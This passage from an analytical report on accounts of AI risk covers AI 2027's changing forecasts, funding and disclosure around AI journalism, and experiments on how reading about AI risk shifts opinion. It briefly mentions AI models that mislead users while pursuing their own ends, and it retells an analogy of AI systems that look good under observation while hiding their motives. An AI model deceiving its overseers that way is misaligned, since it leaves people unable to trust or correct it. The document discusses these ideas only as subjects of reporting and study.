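The bets are an imperfect test because the sums are too small for a careless forecaster to lose much. There is also no standard measure of a whole scenario's accuracy, so Kulveit's judges will have to use their own judgement. Most of the offers the team received were effectively bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so the team asked for conditional bets on what would follow if it did.

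### How the dates moved

The authors lengthened their forecasts during 2025 and shortened them in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the first shortening, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest. The dates in the table are medians, except Kokotajlo's first and last.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
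| April 2025 | AGI: 2027 the most likely year, median somewhat later | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding: 2029 | Full automation of coding: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 |

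The rows are not strictly comparable, because the milestones differ and the assumptions behind the forecasts changed. Forecasts since August 2026 assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. Earlier forecasts did not make clear whether they allowed for such delays.

The November revision followed a METR report on Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises its main finding, that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Four-fifths of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which agrees with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and his co-authors attributed to AI. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead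 of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a probability below 4% for such a speed-up by November.

They then re-estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The earliest median, February 2027, came from their existing model after they discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's figures. That estimate relies on a small fraction of the simulations from a model that had just failed, and they reached no firm conclusion about why it had failed. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

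Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders could not check it. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but thought that many of them should have moved their dates months earlier.

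Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, while METR's report covered only Anthropic. AI may therefore be speeding up one company's research while still failing at long, messy jobs in others. The METR report is better evidence on the scenario's central mechanism, AI accelerating AI research, and Naam's data are better evidence on how much work AI can do unsupervised.

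In his 2025 review, Marcus gave AI agents little chance of truly advancing AI research by the end of that year. He was about right, since the AI 2027 team graded its own scenario and found that agents had helped mainly with coding. He also expected the scenario to be wrong by years if not decades, but it was less than a year late on this step.

### Grades for 2025 and 2026

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post and an early outside check, found that nearly everything the scenario had set for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had taken about six, roughly 83% of the predicted pace, though these were the easiest predictions to verify.

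In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that AI progress has run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would start after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), in December 2027, and end in mid-2029.

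The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and then across them. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75% and their median is 84%, but both give heavy weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lowest of the three figures, which counts in their favour. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too generous, since AI's uplift to research, which drives the whole scenario, stood at only 17% of its predicted level. A member of the team answered that companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario.

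By August 2026 the team had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped from the calculation the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the clearest misses. The table compares several dated predictions with the outcomes.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, of 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
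| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months ahead |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026 | Probably exceeded at Anthropic by November 2026 |

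The scenario's 1.9 is the speedup of software research alone, whereas the 1.7 derived from METR's report is the speedup of all progress, including the part that comes from extra chips. If software research normally supplies half of progress, it would have to run at 2.4 times its normal speed to raise the total to 1.7.

Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose participants expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%. Todd found that forecasters generally underestimated progress, and that the main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Kokotajlo's team belongs in the same group.

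Some critics were right about details. Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, predicted in 2025 that several companies would race closely instead of following one leader, and that China would not "wake up" to a need to catch up. The team answered that most industries have a leader and that a small lead would grow once AI research accelerated. It later recorded its own predictions on both points as misses.

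The AI 2027 team said its largest error was about public opinion. It had forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI in 2027 when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team was underestimating public anger at AIs that can hack on their own. The team replied that the most frightening abilities would stay secret and that Gallup's figures are hard to move, since climate change had just scored 1%.

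The figure has moved less than the team expected. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI, and the nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in September 2026, the latest month available, and below half a percent from May to July. In August the team wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, because AI was plainly more prominent than a year before.

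The wording of the question explains part of the difference. Gallup lets people name any problem, and few think of AI first. When Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gave registered voters a list of 16 issues, 44% called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh. Even if every answer in Gallup's technology category was about AI, the figure would have to roughly quadruple to reach the 4% forecast for 2027.

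## Money and personal ties around the accounts

Kokotajlo's team bet a few hundred dollars on its forecasts. Some people who write about superintelligence receive much larger sums through salaries, grants, licensing fees and investment returns, and some have partners or friends at AI companies. These financial and personal ties can affect a text in five ways.

| Kind of tie | How it could affect the text | A case |
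|---|---|---|
| Control of the copy | The person with the stake decides what the text says | Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publish their own essays on advanced AI |
| Choice of whom to fund | A donor edits nothing but decides which reporters can afford to cover the subject | The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters at large news outlets |
| Access to sources | A writer may go easy on someone whose interviews he needs | Elon Musk gave Tim Urban long interviews in 2015 |
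| The author's job or investments | The author gains if readers accept the claim | Leopold Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm that bets on AI |
| Family and friendship | A writer may judge people he knows more kindly, or hear mostly their side | The technology journalist Casey Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic |

There is little evidence that donors control the content of funded journalism, and even hostile critics of the Tarbell Center do not allege it. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a November 2026 article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, objects to who gets the money but accepts that the center does not dictate what its journalists write. Freedom Bunker, another partisan site, makes the same objection but notes that no grant record ties money to a particular article or episode.

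### The Tarbell Center and its funders

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center in 2022. According to its *Fellowship*, fellows take a three-month course in AI and journalism, then work as newsroom reporters for nine months. They earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows with at least seven years' experience earn up to $135,000. CBS News, MIT Technology Review and TIME have all hosted fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* counted seven fellows in the 2024 class and 16 in the 2025 class, and Amuse on X put the number at 24 in autumn 2026.

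In a 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center wrote that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might bring mass unemployment, AI-enabled bioterrorism or loss of control. It gave journalists' scepticism about this as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough, and attributed the scepticism partly to journalists not having studied the evidence. The center aimed to support 10,000 high-quality stories by 2030.

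Most of its money comes from one source. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records almost $26 million since 2022:

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
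| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | 0.2% |

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing AI catastrophe as one of its main causes. Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long been one of the movement's largest funders.

The database is imperfect. Of the smaller donations, $28,650 came through Manifund's fundraising site. The center returned it in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive in the FTX cryptocurrency group who had pleaded guilty to fraud. The entry also shows nothing from Longview Philanthropy, although Amuse on X reports that the center lists Longview among donors of $1 million or more. Adding $1 million from Longview would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 86%.

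Sources can give different amounts even for a single grant. Open Philanthropy originally listed a 2023 grant for the fellowship at $575,000. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, which copies the funder's entry, gives $999,000 after an update in February 2025. Fox News reported in August 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given the center more than $4.7 million, about a fifth of Manifund's total. The difference is probably mainly due to a $16.8 million grant from February 2026, which makes up most of Manifund's figure and may not have been on the list Fox News used.

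Two of the funders stated the aims of their grants. Open Philanthropy placed the 2023 grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the institute's $150,000 grant as support for reporting on "current & future harms from AI". Both funders wanted more than additional journalism, though reporters who take the money need not share their aims.

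Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ACX Grants, the grant programme of Scott Alexander's blog, as a funder in 2024. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, one of the six accounts, so one of its co-authors has helped to direct money to reporting on AI.

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center began funding whole newsrooms. It had previously given out about $400,000 over four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The new programme is to distribute at least $10 million in 15 months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $500,000. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the center as close to the AI safety movement.

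Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists priorities that include accountability reporting on leading AI companies, investigations of lobbying, and coverage of AI incidents, China and the labour market. The priorities also include AI's "transformative potential", which would allow optimistic stories.

The first two grants went to NPR, the American public radio network. Its Power and Influence team received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Newton and Kevin Roose, received $480,000. NPR (2026) linked the show's debut to the publication of Roose's book, *The AGI Chronicles*, on 6 October. The grant therefore supports the author of a new long-form account of AI, though not the book. Roose told NPR that most coverage of AI was "either cheerleading or doomsaying" and that the show was for people who want to know what is happening.

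Newton also had an earlier connection with the center. Creative Writing News names him as a judge of the center's smaller reporting grants. The two programmes are separate, but the center gave one of its largest grants to a show whose co-host helps choose who receives the smaller ones. Roose told Semafor that Newton's newsletter, Platformer, had worked with the center before and that the center had not interfered with editorial decisions.

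Foundations often pay for public radio. The Sloan Foundation's *National Public Radio, Inc* (2026) records a $975,000 grant for NPR's economics coverage, twice the grant to *Machine Gods*. Coefficient Giving's position is more complicated because it also funds organisations that AI reporters quote and cover. For example, Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI.

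### What readers are told

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the Tarbell Center's donors and its work and the other between the center and the newsrooms it supports. The center does not accept anonymous donations above $10,000, and it asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Crosson told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy from Tarbell". The center says it chooses applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

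NBC News disclosed a funding tie in a story about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and NBC told readers that the Tarbell center paid the reporter's salary and received part of its money from the institute. Amuse on X says that NBC added the note only after OpenAI complained, but cites no document for this. The institute had supplied less than 1% of the center's recorded funding, but readers still needed to know about it because the story was partly about the institute.

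Other disclosures are easier to miss. According to Amuse on X, Crosson told Fox News that host outlets must disclose the fellowship on the reporter's author page. Readers who find an article through a search engine may never open that page. The Dispatch discloses the fellowship in its fellow's biography, while a fellow at USA Today disclosed her funding in an article.

Neither kind of note discloses indirect ties. In November 2026 the fellows at these two outlets quoted the same expert, who worked at a think tank. According to Amuse on X, the think tank's supporters include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn supports the center. A reader of both articles could not tell that the reporters' salaries and the expert's employer had funders in common. The shared funding makes the articles less independent than they look, though it does not make the expert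 wrong.

Transformer, the center's own publication, names Coefficient Giving as its main funder in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. It promises a disclosure whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works there. This promise does not cover other organisations that the funder supports, so a story quoting Redwood Research would need no disclosure. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly and must disclose the tie when writing about its competitors. Reporters do not have to disclose friendships.

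Friendship is hard to regulate because reporters get to know their sources. But leaving it out of conflict-of-interest rules matters in a small field, where authors endorse one another's books.

Newton has disclosed a closer tie. During an interview with an adviser to Anthropic on *Machine Gods*, he told listeners that his fiancé worked at the company, and his ethics page has mentioned it since 2025, according to Freedom Bunker. Transformer would not let a staff reporter in the same position cover Anthropic directly. Disclosure lets the audience allow for a possible bias but not measure it. Transformer's rule removes the conflict, but its coverage also loses the reporter's knowledge of the company.

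### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay news organisations too. *The Lenfest Institute launches 10 million AI news program* (Deck, 2024) describes a $10 million programme for big-city newspapers that OpenAI and Microsoft backed. The Tarbell Center's new fund is the same size, but its aim is different. The center pays for reporting about AI, whereas OpenAI said of the Lenfest programme that AI could help local news thrive. A newspaper that relies on a company's money or tools may hesitate to criticise the company, just as a newsroom that relies on the center may hesitate to dismiss AI risk.

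Licensing deals create a tie for a whole publisher. In 2024 Vox Media, The Atlantic and Condé Nast, which owns WIRED, each signed an agreement that lets OpenAI use their articles. Vox Media discloses the partnership in its stories about OpenAI and states that its reporting is independent. Future Perfect, a section of Vox that often covers AI risk, also discloses a kind of indirect tie that author pages leave out, telling readers that one of the foundations supporting it got its money from an early investor in Anthropic.

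Lawsuits set some publications against the companies they cover. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and mentions the suit in its coverage of the company. Yet by Barakat's count, its reporters still relied mostly on industry for quotations in the following three months.

Paid promotion gives a sponsor far more control than a grant does. WIRED reported in 2026 on a campaign that offered influencers $5,000 a video to promote American AI. Build American AI, the non-profit behind the campaign, advocates the industry-friendly rules preferred by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The non-profit does not reveal its donors. Viewers may therefore not know that a video was paid for or whose money funded it.

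AI companies' success can also fund warnings about AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, which Amuse on X puts at an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of philanthropic money, $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic went public two months later at $83 a share.

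Critics conclude that journalists with this funding have a reason to favour Anthropic over its rivals. But the funders, who gain if Anthropic's shares rise, would lose if their own warnings persuaded governments to stop AI development. According to Freedom Bunker, Moskovitz told the New York Times on the day of the listing that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and urged every leading AI company to slow down.

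Transformer also published criticism that does not fit the critics' theory when it accused Public First Action, an AI safety group, of obscuring the origin of at least $5.5 million. The group's only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given it $20 million, and individual donors to its political committees included Anthropic employees. The article embarrassed people close to Transformer's own funders, though one article cannot prove that a publication is impartial.

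### Authors with a stake

Readers can usually find out where an author works more easily than who funds the publisher. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) describe how advanced AI could make the world healthier and richer, and both men run companies that sell AI. They published the essays without an editor, but readers can see the connection from the byline.

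Amodei has also warned of catastrophe. Some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. If they are right, the same motive would explain both his promises and his warnings, so knowing it doesn't help a reader decide which to doubt.

Aschenbrenner launched his investment firm in 2024, the year his essay appeared, and named it after the essay. Publicity for the essay may attract clients, and readers who believe it may buy shares the firm already owns. But someone who expects AGI by 2027 has good reason to invest accordingly, so the fund may show that he means what he wrote, as a bet would. The fund's returns are a weaker test of the forecast than a bet would be, because shares in chipmakers and power companies can rise for years without AGI.

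Yudkowsky and Soares work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose donors largely share their fears. If either of them changed his mind about the danger, he might lose his job and his reputation. But Yudkowsky helped found the institute, and people often take such jobs because of what they already believe. Their employment gives readers a reason to check whether their book answers the best objections, rather than assume it doesn't.

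Urban published his posts on superintelligence in January 2015, and Musk offered him interviews later that year, so the interviews cannot have influenced those posts. Urban then wrote a long series about Musk and his companies, and in 2017 he met the founders of Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, for another long post. The interviews may have influenced this later work, since a critical writer might not have been invited back. Musk also selected Urban in the first place, having read his work.

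Ties on the sceptical side are less often financial. Hao, an outspoken critic of AI companies, has led a Pulitzer Center programme that trains journalists to cover AI. The Tarbell Center also trains journalists to cover AI, but from a different outlook, and it pays salaries as well. Both programmes can teach useful skills along with an opinion about which harms matter most.

### Whether ties make accounts less accurate

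A funder can change the balance of coverage without editing any of it. Suppose 100 reporters apply for fellowships, 60 of them worried about AI and 40 not. If the funder accepts one in five of the worried applicants and one in ten of the others, it funds 12 reporters who are worried and four who are not. Worried reporters make up 60% of the applicants but 75% of the fellows, even though each fellow writes what he or she thinks. Editorial firewalls do not prevent this because the selection happens before the reporting starts.

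A funder can favour worried applicants without asking about their opinions. The Tarbell Center looks for "understanding of AI", and even a fair test of that would favour worried applicants if, as in Field's survey, people who know the theory of AI risk tend to be more worried about it.

Amuse on X offers more direct evidence. Its author applied for one of the center's reporting grants and was rejected, as was every journalist the author knew who was neutral or favourable towards AI. But the article doesn't say how many people that was or how many applicants the center usually accepts. If it accepted 5% of applicants regardless of their views and ten such journalists applied, the chance that it would reject all ten is

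0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The funders' own descriptions of their grants are better evidence of selection than these rejections.

The effect on the press as a whole may be small. If 300 reporters cover AI and half of them are worried, adding 24 fellows who are all worried raises the share from 50% to 54%. At a newspaper with only one or two AI reporters, a fellow could make a much bigger difference. So could a grant to a popular podcast, which can reach more people than most reporters.

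The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters at the same outlets, so the review cannot show that the fellowship caused the emphasis. The newspaper also notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors without such funding the same incentive.

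Many of the stories it lists are about self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy that data centres use. These are mostly present harms, which Hao and other sceptics want journalists to cover instead of superintelligence. So the fellows have mostly written about subjects other than extinction, even if donors hoped they would warn readers about it. Stories about AI models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends are closer to the funders' concern with loss of control.

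The newspaper also points to The Argument, a magazine that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism about economic growth. The magazine later published a favourable review of a book warning that AI companies risk destroying humanity. The grant may have influenced the review, but it was for a different subject, and the editor might have published the same review without it.

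Critics made a larger claim about coverage of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November 2026 after reports about a relationship that raised national-security questions. The board reinstated him within two weeks. Amuse on X found that seven current fellows had bylines or credits on the story over four days and called it a campaign. But if 30% of all AI reporters wrote about the story in those days, which is plausible for a story about the head of the largest AI chipmaker, about seven of the 24 fellows would have done so without any campaign. The New York Times had broken the story without any of the fellows.

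The fellows' articles did not all make the same point, either. One was about the effect on chip policy, another about who the woman was, and a third about whether Nvidia could survive without its co-founder. Transformer's editor did call for Huang to resign. That post carried no funding note, but Transformer's rules did not require one because Nvidia is not a funder. Freedom Bunker counted five episodes on Huang among the first 11 of *Machine Gods*, but without a count for similar podcasts, that number does not show whether the grant affected the podcast's coverage.

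There is much less evidence about accuracy than about emphasis, and the little there is favours the funded reporters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety organisation, wrote on the center's fundraising page that fellows who had interviewed him made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with, and that they had read the papers and often asked critical questions. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, and a source who shares a reporter's outlook may notice fewer mistakes.

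Muehlhauser and Masley had ties of their own, but the errors they found in Urban's posts and Hao's book were real. Nobody has shown that money caused Hao's mistake.

A funder with a strong view can also pay for a sceptical result. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI catastrophe when it published Muehlhauser's sceptical 2015 report on AI timelines. A reader who dismissed the report because of its funder would have missed one of the more careful treatments of the subject.

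Financial or personal ties can make an account misleading even when every sentence in it is true, because accurate quotations from only one camp give a one-sided picture. A tie is therefore a good reason to ask what the author left out, since fact-checking won't reveal it.

A better test would compare outlets before and after they received funded reporters, with similar outlets that received none. The same design works for licensing deals. Researchers would calculate

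effect = (change at funded outlets) − (change at other outlets)

Suppose the share of AI articles stressing risk rose from 40% to 55% at funded outlets and from 42% to 50% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the funding would be 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points, because the share also rose at outlets without it. Looking only at the funded outlets would give 15 points, about twice as much. No such comparison for AI coverage seems to have been published, but the fellowship's growth from seven reporters to 24 gives researchers many outlets to compare at different dates.

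Outlets that ask for a fellow may already be planning more coverage of AI risk, and this calculation would wrongly credit that coverage to the funding. Researchers could avoid the problem if the center chose at random between equally qualified finalists or equally suitable newsrooms. To measure accuracy, they would also have to check a random sample of claims from both the selected and unselected groups, because a change in emphasis could make coverage more accurate, less accurate or neither.

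## Experiments on what reading about AI risk changes

An account's choice of experts, errors and funding affect public opinion only if reading it changes what people think. Readers who chose an account may already have agreed with it, so experimenters assign people to different texts at random. The groups are then alike on average before reading, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the texts. Researchers have done this with headlines, single arguments, short extracts and packets of articles.

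### Headlines and the distraction hypothesis

The largest study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), also used the least text. It reported three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the reading groups saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about either existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the sets differed in content but not in style.

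The experiments tested what Hoes and Gilardi call the distraction hypothesis. Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this benefits technology companies. If the hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about present harms than people who have read nothing.

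Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If none of the 69 effects existed, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by luck (0.05 × 69 ≈ 3.5), so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. A 1 to 5 scale is four points wide and a 1 to 10 scale is nine, so an effect of 0.28 on the 1 to 5 scale is 7% of its width (0.28 ÷ 4).

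| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Share of scale | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 7% | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 6% | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 3% | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 5% | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 3% | 0.22 |
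| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 2% | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −5% | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 4% | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 1% | 0.71 |

An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest did not change. That is a real but small change for a few seconds' reading, and on the longer scale the effect was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

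The effect also appeared on the vaguest question, which asked participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after their first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The new likelihood question covered only the next ten years. The median date for human-level AI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, so a participant who shared that forecast could accept the whole case for existential risk and still give a low rating.

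The results mostly went against the distraction hypothesis. Most of the effects on worry about present harms were positive. The one clear fall, in Study 2, narrowly missed significance at the 5% level after correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by sample size, gives a fall of about 0.09, or 1% of the scale. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, and as something AI was more capable of causing.

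This answers the hypothesis only as a claim about what individual readers worry about. Critics also argue that newspapers have limited space and legislators limited time. A rating scale can't test that, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while a government with one AI bill to pass has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

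### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, on estimates that averaged 24%.

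Some of the change in estimates was noise. People who answered with a slider changed theirs far more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice.

One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. It was presented, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about AI making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although only two arguments did worse at raising their estimates of the risk. How convincing readers find a text is therefore poor evidence of whether it changes their minds.

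The first poll included counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people then lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. Forty people are too few to settle much, but the reversal suggests that an account's effect may depend on whether it includes objections.

The argument from expert opinion, which gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, was the least effective. A commenter suggested that participants who start well above 5% may lower their estimate when they see the experts' figure. Long-form accounts rely heavily on expert surveys, as Urban's did for his 2060 date, and their authors usually expect the figures to alarm readers, but the figures may reassure readers who were already more worried than the experts.

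The predicted date of an AI risk may matter less to readers than arguments over timelines suggest. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment from March 2024 in which three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no date. People who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. The political scientist Anil Menon, who worked on the study, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Losing a job is a more familiar danger than extinction, so readers may already have had firmer opinions about it.

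### A three-minute explainer on superintelligence

A pilot study that Noah Wilson posted on the Effective Altruism Forum reported a much larger effect. A hundred Americans each read one of four short texts, which took them three minutes on average, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

One text was a short explainer on superintelligence, adapted from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some only want the child's approval, and some plan to take the money. All of them interview well, and the child can't tell them apart. The child stands for humanity and the interviews for AI training, in which developers select a system by how it behaves under observation because they cannot read its motives. Of the readers of this text, 52% said they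 had become moderately or much more concerned, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

With 25 readers per text, 52% is 13 people, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The question is a bigger problem than the sample size. Wilson did not measure concern before the reading. He asked people afterwards how the text had affected them, and people are bad at remembering what they thought even a few minutes earlier. Someone who was already worried may report that worry as a change. The AI Impacts polls recorded estimates before and after reading, and only a fifth of participants raised theirs. The texts and questions differed, but the gap between 20% and 79% is too wide for better writing to explain entirely.

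Participants may also have told Wilson what he hoped to hear. Psychologists call this a demand effect, where people guess a study's purpose and adjust their answers to suit it, out of politeness or because they think that is the correct response. A question about how a warning has affected someone's concern makes the purpose easy to guess. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, whom he thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI risk.

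Nobody in the pilot read a neutral text, so the effect of the warnings cannot be separated from the effects of the question, the occasion and the wish to be helpful. If 60% of people who had read an article about office software also said they were more concerned about AI, the effect of the warnings would be 79 − 60 = 19 percentage points, and the other influences would account for the remaining 60.

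Wilson concluded that the pilot confirmed a "moderate" effect on concern, citing a Cohen's f of 0.228. In his analysis, this statistic measures how much the average scores of the four groups differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four texts had been equally effective or equally ineffective. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.18). A story about humans gradually losing control had the highest average and a text on instrumental convergence the lowest. This would fit the common belief that stories persuade better than abstract reasoning, but the pilot was too small to show that they do.

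The control group in the headline experiments saw nothing, which left room for demand effects, since people who had just read five headlines about the end of humanity could guess what the researchers were interested in. The music argument is a better control, because participants believed they were reading a case for AI risk and any urge to agree with it should have been the same. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered trial from research on AI and jobs, the control group watches an educational video on the Coase theorem, a piece of economics about bargaining. This equalises time and attention but does less about demand effects, because viewers of the economics video have no reason to report more worry about AI.

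### Extracts for expert readers

Field tried short texts on people who build or study AI. After asking his 111 respondents which safety concepts they knew, he gave them an extract that took less than five minutes to read. A computer chose one of four at random:

- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell;
- the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", mostly about other technologies;
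- a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, with no mention of AGI or extinction, as the baseline.

Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Agreement with that statement fell slightly and support for researchers' concern about catastrophe rose slightly, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's extract the most plausible. Russell co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, and Field mentions interviews by Vael Gates with around 100 AI researchers, who preferred technical material by people in their own field.

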